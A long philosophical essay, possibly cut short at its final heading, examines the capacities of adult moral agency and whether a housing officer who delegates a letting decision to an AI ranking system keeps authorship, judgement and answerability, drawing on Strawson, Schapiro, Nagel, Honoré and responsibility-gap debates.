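# The capacities that make up adult moral agency, and whether they can be separated when decisions are delegated to machines

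## What adult moral agency is, and what it means to delegate a decision

Moral agency is the ability to act on moral reasons. A moral agent is a being that has this ability and that other people can fittingly hold responsible for what it does, by blaming it, thanking it, or asking it to explain itself. Most adults are moral agents. Newborns are not, and neither are storms, even though storms can cause great harm. Philosophers disagree about what the ability consists of. This matters in practice because adults now delegate some of their decisions to computer systems whose standing as moral agents is doubtful at best.

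For example, a housing officer might have one flat to let and two households that qualify for it. One is a mother with two young children who share a damp room. The other is a man just home from hospital who can no longer climb the stairs to his front door. The council's rules contain no tie-breaker. The officer may choose to use a computer system that ranks applicants.

Her decision involves five capacities. One is authorship, which means that if the family gets the flat and the man falls on his stairs a month later, she can see the fall as partly her doing. She needs judgement to choose one household, because she cannot know how either will fare and no rule decides between them. Care is a lasting concern for the people on the forms, and it makes her stop at the word "damp" next to a child's age. Answerability means being open to a demand for her reasons, which the household that loses may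 make. Self-regulation means correcting herself when she notices, with nobody checking, that she is leaning towards the applicant who was politer on the telephone.

The division into five is a tool of analysis, and philosophers divide the same material in other ways. Shoemaker (2020), in *Responsibility*, lists theories that recognise one, two or three kinds of responsibility, and calls the field "alphabet soup".

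### Agents and patients

The decision can hurt everyone on the two application forms, including the small children. Philosophers call a being whose interests count for their own sake a moral patient. The children are moral patients but not yet full agents. Others owe them concern, but nobody holds them to account for the state of the room. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) describes this as a contrast between recipients and actors, and illustrates agency with a case in which Tommy has destroyed Marvin's house. The damage is the same in every version of the case, but whether Tommy did wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being.

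The common view is that all moral agents are also moral patients, so anyone who can be responsible can also be wronged. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient, and she argues that agency does not require consciousness. In the housing case, this lets us ask whether the ranking system could be responsible for a letting, which is the question that bears on delegation, without first settling whether anyone could wrong the system.

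Semler also finds that philosophers have used "moral agency" in eight senses. Some mean having moral obligations, others deserving praise and blame, and others acting competently in moral matters. Because a being can be an agent in one sense but not another, she distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who are also responsible for those acts. The definition above describes the second, more demanding kind.

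A person's capacity also differs from her exercise of it and from her status. A capacity is an ability, exercise is using that ability on a particular occasion, and status is the standing others grant her because she has it. An officer who ticks the top name on the ranking without opening the files has the capacity for judgement but has not exercised it. She still has her status, and the losing household will write to her for an explanation. "The officer decided" may then be true only in the sense that she holds the status of decision-maker.

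### Why adulthood marks the line

The English philosopher P. F. Strawson gave the most influential account of that status in his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He approached responsibility through everyday feelings such as resentment, gratitude and hurt, which he called reactive attitudes. These are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone steps on your foot, your resentment fades when you learn that they stumbled or were pushed. Such an excuse covers one act and doesn't change the person's standing. With a small child, or an adult with severe psychosis, people suspend the reactive attitudes far more widely. They take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. An Open University text on the lecture describes an intermediate case, in which others temporarily do not regard a generally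 responsible adult as fully responsible.

In *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, Shoemaker (2022) identifies a core assumption of Strawson's view, that the capacities for accountability are simply the capacities for "ordinary adult human relationships". On this view, an adult is someone who can make demands of others and answer the demands they make in return.

Theorists disagree about whether being a responsible agent depends on a person's capacities or on how others respond to that person. Shoemaker reports in his 2020 survey that several interpreters take Strawson to hold that people are responsible because it is appropriate to hold them responsible, whereas earlier theorists assumed a fact of the matter that exists before anyone reacts. If appearances and reactions settled the question, a society might come close to making a computer a responsible agent by treating it as one.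 Semler describes a proposal of roughly this kind by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who would ask how an entity appears to us rather than which capacities it has. She objects that proposals to revise the concept of moral agency often fail to explain why it needs revising.

A better reason for keeping capacity and status apart is that communities get status wrong. Shoemaker points out that hardly anyone lacks the capacities altogether. Much more often, people withdraw their expectations of someone in one area, for instance of a depressed friend in matters that require motivation, and that person then loses fellow-feeling and recognition too. This loss may even damage the capacities themselves. Shoemaker cites the psychiatric philosopher Jonathan Glover, who talked at length with violent patients at Broadmoor, a secure hospital, and found that they had a weak sense of moral identity and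 childhoods full of humiliation and disrespect. Interviews about the distant past cannot establish what caused what, and Shoemaker's conclusion is conditional, but the interviews make it hard to assume that denying people status does them no harm.

Strawson described the line between adults and children but did little to justify it. The American philosopher Tamar Schapiro tried to justify it in *What is a child?* (1999). She begins by observing that to treat someone like a child is to treat her life as not quite hers to lead and her choices as not quite hers to make. Between adults this is normally an insult, so Schapiro asks what could make it right towards a child.

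Paternalism toward children is usually justified on the grounds that children choose badly. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro calls this the proficiency argument and finds it insufficient, because adults also choose badly and keep the right to do so. An injured adult, for example, may refuse treatment that would save her life. Howard Cohen, who wanted equal rights for children, had already argued that if children lack experience, they should have advisers, as adults have lawyers, who offer help without imposing it. Schapiro thinks that anyone who holds Cohen's strict view of paternalism needs a different argument for treating children differently from adults. She calls it the attributability argument, and it holds that a child cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully her own.

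In one of Schapiro's examples, a father lets his two-year-old pick her pyjamas but is ready to overrule her on a cold night. If he tried to force his wife into warmer pyjamas, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child. In another, his six-year-old draws on his desk in marker pen. He may insist on an apology, but he feels disappointed, whereas he would feel wronged if his wife had done it. In Schapiro's terms, a child's voice has "consultative" force, meaning that an adult must ratify what the child proposes, while an adult's voice has "authoritative" force because she can ratify her own proposals.

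This rests on a distinction between producing an action and authoring it, which Schapiro explains by comparison with property. I can hold a thing without owning it, or own it without holding it. Similarly, a person produces an action when her beliefs and desires cause it, and authors it when she claims it as representing her and accepts that others may hold her to it. A person can author an action without producing it, as when a company director takes responsibility for an employee's blunder. Schapiro claims that children, conversely, produce actions that they do not yet fully author.

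*Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus, 2015) places Schapiro in a tradition, going back to Aristotle, that represents childhood as a state of lacking. A reader who does philosophy with schoolchildren objects, in *What is a child*, a commentary from PLATO, an organisation devoted to such teaching, that some people under seventeen speak in their own voices and some over twenty-one do not. Schapiro can partly reply that she is justifying a general practice, not each application of it, and that a general practice can use an age limit that fits some individuals badly. This reply does not support her picture of children as still partly ruled by instinct. Her argument is weaker here, because this is a psychological claim and she supports it with Kant and everyday observation.

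The distinction between choosing well and choosing for oneself survives the objection. Even if the ranking system predicted hardship better than the officer does, that would not make her a child whose decisions need someone else's approval. The difference in proficiency would still matter a great deal. Schapiro's adult is free to make a mess of her own life, but the officer is allocating a flat that other people need, and nobody has a right to be careless with that.

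Adults can also live like children by choice. In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defined minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. He called it self-incurred when a person has the understanding but lacks the resolve to use it. His examples are people who let a book understand for them, a spiritual adviser act as their conscience and a doctor decide their diet. "I need not think, if only I can pay," he wrote. Such people have an adult's capacity but do not exercise it. Kant added that this dependence becomes harder to leave, and that people who have never tried to think for themselves really cannot do so for the time being. He compared them to toddlers who have never tried to walk without a walking cart. He offered this as an observation about his contemporaries, without further evidence.

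Kant allows people to follow direction. In his view, a soldier on duty must obey orders, and a clergyman must teach the creed of the church that employs him. Each remains free to criticise the order or the creed in print, as a scholar addressing the public. A clergyman who came to find the creed contrary to inner religion would have to resign. Similarly, the housing officer can follow the council's allocation rules without becoming a minor in Kant's sense, provided she keeps asking whether the rules and the ranking are any good.

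### Two accounts of the capacities required

Most current theories explain the capacity for responsibility as some form of reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons for acting and to act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the mechanism that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how that same mechanism would have operated had the reasons been different. It must be receptive, which means that across a range of such situations it would recognise sufficient reasons to act otherwise, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an observer could understand. It must also be reactive, which means that it would lead the person to act on such a reason. This second requirement is much weaker, since the person need only do so in one possible situation, because Fischer and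 Ravizza think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

Suppose the officer chose the family. She was receptive if she would have recognized reasons to choose differently, such as a doctor's letter warning that the man would be back in hospital within weeks. She was reactive if at least one such reason would have changed her decision. Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism behind the decision must be her own, and it becomes hers when she comes to see herself as the source of her actions and as a fair target for other people's reactions.

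Alfred Mele criticised the low bar for reactivity with the example of a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he misses a family wedding next door, although he would leave the house if it caught fire. The man passes the test, but few people would blame him for missing the wedding. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013), David Brink and Dana Nelkin set stricter conditions. A responsible person needs cognitive competence, the ability to tell right from wrong and recognise the reasons that bear on a choice. She also needs volitional competence, the ability to form an intention in line with her judgement and carry it through despite fear, temptation or low spirits. Her situation must also leave her room to use both. Brink and Nelkin unite these conditions under the idea that blame is fair only if the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

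The last condition matters for anyone who works alongside a machine. A manager who threatens to dismiss officers for departing from the machine's ranking, or who allows them only ninety seconds for each case, leaves their competence intact but takes away much of their opportunity to use it.

Both accounts cover judgement and self-regulation best of the five capacities, though neither covers them fully. Receptivity and cognitive competence belong to judgement, but they guarantee only that the officer can recognise the reasons on each side, and she may recognise them all and still not know whom to choose. Reactivity and volitional competence are close to self-regulation, and Brink and Nelkin describe this side more convincingly. But self-regulation also includes checking whether one is following one's better judgement, and a person may be able to follow hers yet seldom check. Authorship has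 a counterpart in Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the person's own, but no separate place in Brink and Nelkin's scheme. Answerability is at most implicit in both accounts. Someone who can recognise reasons could presumably state them, but neither account requires her to be open to anyone's questions.

Care is the largest omission from both accounts. An officer could in principle satisfy either one while registering a child's cough as a relevant consideration and feeling nothing about it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone could remain like this. As Semler recounts, rationalists after Kant ground moral agency in reason, sentimentalists after Hume ground it in emotion, and the two camps still argue over people with psychopathy. If those people fail to see other people's interests as reasons at all, then care is part of receptivity.

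This is consistent with the two theories, because they describe the minimum a person needs before it is fair to blame her, while the five capacities are what she uses when she decides responsibly. An officer can easily meet that minimum and still make a bad decision about the flat.

### Degrees of delegation

To delegate is to give another person or a machine the task of making or carrying out a decision that was one's own to make. The council delegates if it orders every officer to follow the ranking, and an officer delegates if she chooses to use it herself. Both kinds of delegation can take several forms.

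| Degree | What the system produces | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts about each household, such as time on the waiting list | Compares the households and chooses |
| Recommendation | A ranking of the two households | Chooses, with the ranking as advice |
| Decision subject to approval | A selected household | Confirms or rejects the selection |
| Decision without review | A letting that takes effect by itself | Nothing in the individual case |

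The step from recommendation to approval is easy to overlook because the officer has the last word in both cases. When she receives a recommendation, she still asks who should have the flat, but when she is given a selection to approve, she asks whether anything is wrong with it. A busy person can decide that nothing is wrong without comparing the households at all. Approval is meant to be ratification, whereas in Schapiro's terms a recommendation has consultative force and a decision without review has authoritative force.

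The way a decision is delegated in practice may differ from the formal arrangement. An officer who always takes the top name has turned a recommendation into a decision without review, regardless of the written procedure. Whoever selects the facts also does part of the judging, so someone who leaves the stairs out of the file has partly decided against the man.

A colleague, unlike a machine, is a moral agent who can take on a delegated decision as her own. These degrees do not capture that difference. Semler argues that existing AI systems are not agents in this sense, and that delegating moral decisions to them is therefore wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because a mere behaviour replaces a moral action. The argument seems strongest against decisions without review, because when the officer still makes the choice herself, there is still an action to evaluate.

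### Three questions about separability

One capacity is separable from another if a person can exercise the first to a normal standard while the second is absent or while somebody else exercises the second. The question "Can the capacities be separated?" therefore combines three questions.

One question is whether the concepts differ, for example whether judgement means something different from care, or authorship from answerability. Philosophers settle this by definition and example, as Schapiro does with producing and authoring. Her case also shows that one capacity can be separable from another without the reverse being true. A director may author what she did not produce, but whether anyone can produce an action without authoring it is in dispute. Schapiro notes that her fellow Kantian Christine Korsgaard has argued that nobody can.

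Another question is whether the capacities can be separated in people. Two concepts may differ even if the capacities they describe always grow and fail together, just as "having a heart" and "having kidneys" differ in meaning but apply to the same animals. The evidence has to come from development, illness and injury. The exemptions Shoemaker describes suggest that the capacities can be separated, since people exempt a depressed man in one area and someone with psychopathy in another. But an exemption is a change of status, and it shows what others believe about a person's capacity, which they may be wrong about.

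The remaining question is the practical one of whether the officer can hand over the work of one capacity and keep the rest. Answering the other two questions does not settle it. Two people might divide the work of capacities that always occur together in one person, as when one partner reads the map and the other drives. Even if a patient can lose one capacity and keep another, the work of the two might be hard to divide, because using one provides what the other needs. If the system weighs the two households and the mother then asks why she lost, the officer can explain why she trusts the system but may have nothing to say about the mother's own case.

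## When consequences count as one's own

Authorship is the relation that makes an outcome a person's own doing, and not merely something that happened. The corresponding capacity is the ability to recognise and accept this relation. Schapiro's contrast between producing and authoring was about actions. Outcomes are harder cases because they also depend on events that nobody chose.

Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone its author. If the family gets the flat and the man falls on his stairs, the housing officer's decision is one cause of the fall, but so are the steep stairs and the friend who rang his doorbell, and few people would call the fall the friend's doing. Authorship does not require intention, since the officer never wanted him to fall. It does not require foresight either. She could have foreseen the fall from his form, but she could not have foreseen a newly inspected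 boiler in the flat leaking and making the children ill. If that had happened, she would still be the person who put them there.

Owning a consequence is also different from being to blame for it. The officer may have compared the households carefully, chosen as well as anyone could, and still see the fall as partly her doing. An officer who picks a name without opening the files deserves blame even if both households thrive, although she then has no harm to own. The outcome belongs in a description of what the first officer did, which was to leave a man on stairs he could not climb, whereas the friend only rang a bell. Philosophers have no agreed rule for which consequences such descriptions should include.

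### The lorry driver

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976). A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. A bystander regrets that the child died, but the driver regrets that he killed the child, and he may feel a need to make amends. Williams called this agent-regret. Friends will rightly try to talk the driver out of it, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who was too easily consoled.

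Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes agent-regret as distress about consequences that a person caused but is not morally responsible for. He describes Williams's driver as sober, attentive and driving slowly enough, and notes that Williams still expects something like self-reproach from him. This is puzzling because the driver would be reproaching himself for a fault he knows he did not commit. The puzzle is smaller if the painful thought is "I killed a child", which is true. The driver can think this, and want to speak to the parents, without believing that he drove badly.

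The American philosopher Thomas Nagel described the driver in roughly this way in his reply to Williams, also called *Moral Luck* and reprinted in McCracken and Stanley's *Responsibility and Moral Luck*. Nagel wrote that a faultless driver will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself, so his case is not one of moral luck. Moral luck arises when something beyond a person's control affects how others judge him morally. Nagel therefore changed the example so that the driver had neglected to have his brakes checked. This driver has little to blame himself for if no child runs out, but if one does and the brakes fail, he will blame himself for a death, although he was equally negligent in both cases.

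In cases like this, Nagel suggested, people seem to determine blame by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. A small fault that leads to a death therefore brings a lot of blame, but no fault brings none, however bad the outcome. This explains why the faultless driver can cause a death and deserve no blame for it.

Decisions under uncertainty fit the formula less well. In 1825 the Decembrists persuaded Russian troops to rebel against the tsar. Nagel wrote that they would be heroes had they won, but they lost and bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the men who followed them. When someone makes such a decision, "how things turn out determines what he has done". Nagel denied that this is only hindsight, because a person can often say in advance how the verdict will depend on the outcome. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs back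 upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has only been careless if it has not.

Like the rebellion, the letting is a decision under uncertainty, but the Decembrists could have stayed at home, whereas the officer had to disappoint one household and had no safe option. It seems harsh to say that the fall makes her careful choice wrong, though it does change what she has to live with and, perhaps, what she should now do for the man.

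### Honoré's bet

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré went further and argued that owning outcomes is part of being a person. He made the argument in a 1988 essay on responsibility and luck, later included in *Responsibility and Fault* (1999). He thought that to act is in effect to bet on how things will go. A person gets the credit if things go well, even for the part that was luck, but if they go badly she bears the discredit and may owe an apology or compensation, even if she was not at fault. Honoré called this outcome responsibility and distinguished it from blame.

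He gave two reasons for accepting the bet. First, it is fair, because anyone of ordinary competence will win more often than she loses. Second, people would have no history or character of their own without it. What a person has done consists largely of results, such as a house she built or a friend she hurt, and if none of these were hers, little would distinguish her life from anyone else's.

The argument from fairness is weaker because a thousand safe deliveries do not make up for killing a child, and a person with poor abilities may lose most of her bets. The argument from identity does not depend on wins outnumbering losses. It also applies to good outcomes, which discussions of blame tend to leave out. If the officer takes pride when the child's cough clears up in the new flat, she can't treat the man's fall as mere bad luck. Her employer has to be consistent too. If a council attributes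 every letting that goes well to the ranking system and every one that goes badly to the officer, she bears the losses of the bet but gets none of the winnings.

### The objection from control

Many philosophers think that moral judgments of a person can depend only on what she controls. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, call this the control principle and illustrate it with a driver whose wheel comes off. If she has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure, she is blameless for the damage.

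The principle is persuasive when applied to housing. Suppose two officers make the same choice with the same care. In one case the man falls on the stairs, and in the other he moves in with his sister and never uses the stairs again. Nothing about the officers differs, so it seems unfair to judge them differently. Michael Zimmerman, who defends this view, says that a negligent driver who kills someone is "to blame for more events" than an equally negligent driver who kills no one, but is not more to blame.

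Nagel agreed that the principle is intuitive, and thought its appeal created a problem. A person does not control her temperament, the situations she meets or the causes that shaped her. Even her decisions are subject to luck, since a coughing fit can interrupt one, as the philosopher Joel Feinberg observed. If moral judgement has to leave out everything beyond a person's control, almost nothing remains to judge. Nagel regarded this as a paradox and offered no solution. He therefore did not refute the principle, and a determined sceptic can keep it by accepting that nobody is responsible for anything.

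Margaret Urban Walker offered a more direct reply in a 1991 essay, which McCracken and Stanley also reprint. She imagines a driver whose negligence kills someone. He admits the negligence and accepts blame for it, but insists that the death was just his bad luck. Walker thinks we would see something wrong with him that went deeper than the original offence. She then imagines a society of "pure agents", who answer only for what they control. They would injure one another as often as we do, but could disregard the results, and the injured would have no claim on them. In her view, we are responsible for more than we control, and people of integrity accept this.

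Walker makes a good case that people need those who harm them to respond. But a duty to respond could rest on authorship alone, so her examples don't prove that the unlucky driver is more culpable than the lucky one. Some of them don't involve authorship, such as the friend who turns to you in desperate need after his wife's death, which you did not cause. Zimmerman's position is also compatible with authorship, because saying that a driver is to blame for more events treats those events as his. The control principle may limit how much blame a person deserves, but it is no reason for her to deny that she brought about the outcome.

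### Tracing an outcome to an earlier choice

In another of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver's car swerves onto the pavement. The driver may be unable to steer at that moment, and if only control at the time counted, being drunk would excuse him. Philosophers deal with such cases by "tracing" responsibility for the outcome back to an earlier choice. The driver was sober when he decided to drink, and he knew he would be driving home. Tracing normally requires that the person was responsible for the earlier choice and could reasonably have foreseen the kind of outcome that followed.

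Manuel Vargas questioned the foresight requirement in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). His example is Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself more of a jerk because such boys are popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses employees without noticing how cruelly he does it. Most people would blame him, but at fifteen he could not have foreseen the dismissals. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff needed to foresee only that he would treat people badly in some way.

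Whether tracing makes a person responsible for what a machine does can depend on how precisely she must have foreseen the outcome. Suppose the officer decides in January to let the system allocate flats by itself, and in June it passes over the man because it treats his short stay in hospital as a sign of good health. She could have foreseen that the system would sometimes miss somebody in serious need, but not that it would make this particular error. If general foresight is enough, tracing will nearly always succeed, but it will also make her responsible for nearly every mistake her tools make. If she must have foreseen the particular error, tracing will often fail.

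A reasonable middle position is to ask what she could have found out in January. If the supplier's own tests showed that the system handled hospital patients badly, and she never asked for them, her neglect resembles the failure to check the brakes. If she asked, tested the system and kept a way for applicants to complain, there may be no fault in January to which what happened in June can be traced. If the council ordered her to use the system, tracing leads to the council.

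Tracing is a way of finding fault, but a person can be the author of a consequence without being at fault. An officer who adopted the system with all due care is in that position, like the lorry driver. She also authored something different from what she would have by choosing the family herself. She never decided against this man, but in January she chose a procedure for people she had not met, and she can own the fall as a result of that procedure.

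### The responsibility gap

In a 2004 essay that introduced the term "responsibility gap", Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Kneer and Christen reconstruct his argument as follows.

1. A person is justly responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what produced it.
2. A learning system changes its behaviour over time in ways that its makers, owners and users can neither fully predict nor fully control.
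3. In some cases, therefore, none of these people can justly be held responsible for a harm that the system causes.
4. The system cannot be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody who is justly responsible for them, even though they seem to call for someone.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, quotes one of Matthias's examples, a system that learns to detect lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less precaution against false alarms. A healthy patient may therefore receive a frightening and expensive diagnosis. This harm can be traced to a human choice to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. But that choice was probably reasonable, and if so, no one is at fault for the patient's harm.

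A harm can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. When a storm destroys a house, for example, everyone agrees that nobody is to blame, though the owner may want someone to be. Johannes Himmelreich proposes that a gap exists only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Da Silva finds these conditions plausible. The comparison with a human explains why the gap feels like an injustice. Kneer and Christen asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a pilot, either a human or an AI system, that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong in both cases.

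Himmelreich himself rejects the third step of the argument, at least for weapons. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, even though the weapon selects its targets. Someone who cannot predict any single output may still decide whether to deploy a system, where, and with what limits. This is a good objection to any argument that infers a lack of control from unpredictability alone. It is less effective when the person deploying the system has little power over it, such as a council officer using software the council bought.

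Daniel Tigard's reply starts from the several meanings of "responsible". Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still be able to give reasons, which would satisfy part of what the injured person wants. Da Silva objects that a person can receive a full explanation and still lack an apology or compensation. That seems right, although an explanation is worth having. Some writers add that a person can choose to take on the duty to answer.

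Peter Königs (2022) asks why responsibility gaps should worry us even if they exist, and thinks that those who argue for their existence have been unclear about when they occur. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports his point that courts can justify sanctions by their future benefits, without finding anyone who deserves to suffer, and that this may satisfy the public's desire for justice. Gogoshin grants that AI creates gaps but denies that they are new or that they threaten anything we should care about. She thinks the practice of blaming is already flawed and often harmful, and that we can get its real benefits, such as encouraging responsible behaviour, without it.

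There is good evidence that responsibility gaps are older than learning machines. Da Silva recounts Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts failed to identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. A committee of three can also produce a gap. Suppose it will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority approves each of three points. If each member rejects a different point, and therefore opposes the cut, every point still passes by two votes to one and the cut goes ahead.

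Gogoshin is right that such cases make AI less special, but automation can still make the problem more common. If councils replace individual decisions with automatic ones, more applicants will be in the position of the ferry's victims. They will lose someone to blame, which Königs and Gogoshin think they can do without. They will also lose someone who regards the outcome as her own doing and therefore goes to see how they are. Sanctions and compensation schemes cannot fill that role, and a person who adopts the system can fill it only if she recognises the outcome as partly her own doing.

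### Feeling like the author

Experiments suggest that people recognise consequences as their own less readily when someone else directs them. *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which pairs of female students took turns as "agent" and "victim". The agent pressed a key and heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. In one condition, she freely chose whether the press would also harm the victim. The harm was a loss of five pence or, in a separate group, a painful electric shock, and each harm earned the agent five pence. In another condition, an experimenter stood beside the agent and told her each time whether to inflict the harm.

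After each press, the agent estimated the delay before the tone. People tend to judge such delays as shorter when they act deliberately than when someone else moves their finger. Psychologists call this temporal binding, and many use it to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They hope that participants cannot adjust their estimates to make themselves look better.

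| Measure | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated delay, first experiment (58 people) | 370 ms | 437 ms |
| Estimated delay, second experiment (20 people) | 366 ms | 424.5 ms |
| Responsibility people said they felt, second experiment | 87% | 35% |

The delay estimates under orders did not differ measurably from those in a control condition in which the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down. But participants rated their own responsibility at 18% when someone else moved their finger, about half of what they accepted for obeying, so they apparently still knew the difference between obeying an order and being moved. In the first experiment, the free choices always came before the orders, to keep the orders from influencing those choices, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the change.

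Psychologists also dispute what the delay estimates measure. *Human bodies in virtual worlds*, a review of virtual-reality studies, describes binding as absent or much weaker when people move passively or watch others act. But according to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, newer studies find comparable binding without any intended action, and any effect of intention is small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* cites research that attributes binding to causation, with attention and predictability as possible contributors. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* likewise derives binding from the judgement that one event caused another.

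If these critics are right, the students who obeyed orders may simply have paid less attention to the tone. This dispute does not affect the ratings of responsibility, but participants can lower their ratings to excuse themselves, which is why the experimenters wanted an indirect measure. The safest conclusion is that people report feeling much less responsible under orders, and that the evidence for a change that self-reports don't capture is uncertain.

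Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, added a commander who told the agent to deliver shocks. Using the same disputed measure, they found a reduced sense of agency in both the commanders and the agents who received orders, so the feeling does not simply move to the person in charge. If the result holds for machines, an officer who delegates to one may feel less agency even though she gave the instructions.

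In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied people who supervise a machine. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. For each video, they had seven seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or only one of the actions available, depending on the group, and greyed out any others as unsafe. It always left the correct action available except in the last video, where every action led to a crash so that all participants would experience one. Participants then rated their responsibility on a seven-point scale.

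People who had only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ measurably from one another. The effect was large. A standard conversion of the reported test statistic suggests that the number of options accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranked ratings. People with one option also felt that they had less influence on the crash and knew less about the situation. They made better decisions than the others, but cutting the options from six to two did not measurably improve decisions. It is unclear whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract reports no change in the AI's rating and the results section reports a significant change.

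All the groups faced a final crash that nobody could have prevented, and those with real options still felt more responsible. Some of this may come from earlier crashes that they could have avoided. But the feeling may also depend on having had a choice, whether or not any choice would have helped. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might therefore offer "pseudo-choices". A system could show the housing officer three names, two of them obviously ineligible, and she might still feel responsible for lettings that the system had in effect decided.

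A person can thus feel like the author of an act without being its author, or the reverse. The students who obeyed orders pressed a key that hurt someone, and they could have stopped. Caspar and colleagues accordingly say that their result does not legitimise the defence of "only obeying orders". The drone supervisors with one option, by contrast, had less to decide, so their lower ratings may have been accurate. One cannot tell these cases apart from ratings alone, without knowing what the person could have done. People can also take advantage of the difference between being the author and feeling like it, for example by giving a machine vague instructions and letting it cheat for them, or by disowning a message that it drafted and they sent.

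Some accounts link the feeling that an action is one's own more closely to the fact that it is. Schapiro thinks that a person authors an action partly by claiming it, and Fischer and Ravizza require her to see herself as the source of what she does. On these accounts, an officer who no longer regarded any letting as her own would have lost part of what makes her an author. A passing feeling of distance is much less serious. Claiming an action means accepting that others may hold her to it, and she can do that even when the decision does not feel like hers, just as she could visit the man in hospital without feeling that she put him there.

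## Judgement under uncertainty

The housing officer can take responsibility for the letting as a choice between two households only if she actually made that choice, which takes judgement because no rule determines which household should get the home. Judging involves several steps, though other people see only the signature, and a person can be good at some steps and bad at others. Some patients with brain injuries, for example, can still describe their options well but choose disastrously.

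The officer begins by noticing what matters. Damp, a child's age and a flight of stairs appear in the files among pages of income figures, and nothing on the form marks them as important. She then frames the options. The form lists two, the family or the man, but she might find another, such as asking a ground-floor tenant in the man's building to swap homes with him, which would leave the empty flat for the family. Next she estimates how each household would fare under each option, including how likely the man is to fall. Then she weighs a small chance of a broken hip against a near certainty of another winter of coughing, and another officer who agreed with all her estimates could still weigh these harms differently.

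She must also judge whether she knows enough to decide. A call to the hospital might tell her that the man will be walking normally by spring, but reaching the right doctor could take a week, and the flat would stand empty while two households waited. Finally she commits by signing the letting and no longer treating the question as open. In practice the steps overlap, since a doubt that arises while she is weighing the options may send her back to the files. Separating them is still useful because a machine may take over one and leave the others to her.

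### Practical wisdom

Aristotle called excellence in this kind of work *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that it concerns what to do, and distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns things that cannot be otherwise, and from craft, which aims at a product. He observed that young people can be excellent mathematicians but do not seem to be practically wise, because practical wisdom also deals with particular cases, which people learn about from experience. Someone who knows only that chicken is good for people will do better at making them healthy than someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest but not which meats are light. Similarly, an officer may accept that the neediest household should come first but fail to recognise need in an applicant who is too proud to describe it.

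Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find the means to any goal. A clever officer could make an excellent case for letting the flat to her cousin. Practical wisdom requires good goals as well, so Aristotle concluded that nobody can have it without a good character. If he was right, good judgement cannot be fully separated from care.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) apply this tradition to machines whose workings users cannot inspect. They describe practical wisdom as a "meta-virtue" that people use when precise rules don't settle what to do, for instance to find the mean between cowardice and recklessness or to choose between two conflicting recommendations. On the view they favour, a virtuous person usually sees what a situation calls for and needs rules only in the exceptional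 cases where even an experienced person is unsure.

This view is less convincing for public housing than for a person's private life. Applicants can't check whether an officer sees a case correctly, and a rule gives them some protection if she doesn't. Aristotle gave rules a larger role in his discussion of equity in Book V. He wrote that laws have to be written in general terms, and that some cases turn out badly as a result. In those cases the equitable person corrects the law as the lawgiver would have done had he been there. Aristotle compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

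Following a rule also takes judgement. Suppose the council gives priority to households with a medical need. The officer has to decide whether a child's cough in a damp room is a medical need, and a second rule defining "medical need" would also take judgement to apply. Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that if applying a rule always took another rule, nobody could apply any rule. The officer also has to recognise the unusual case in which applying the rule correctly would defeat its purpose.

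### Prediction and judgement

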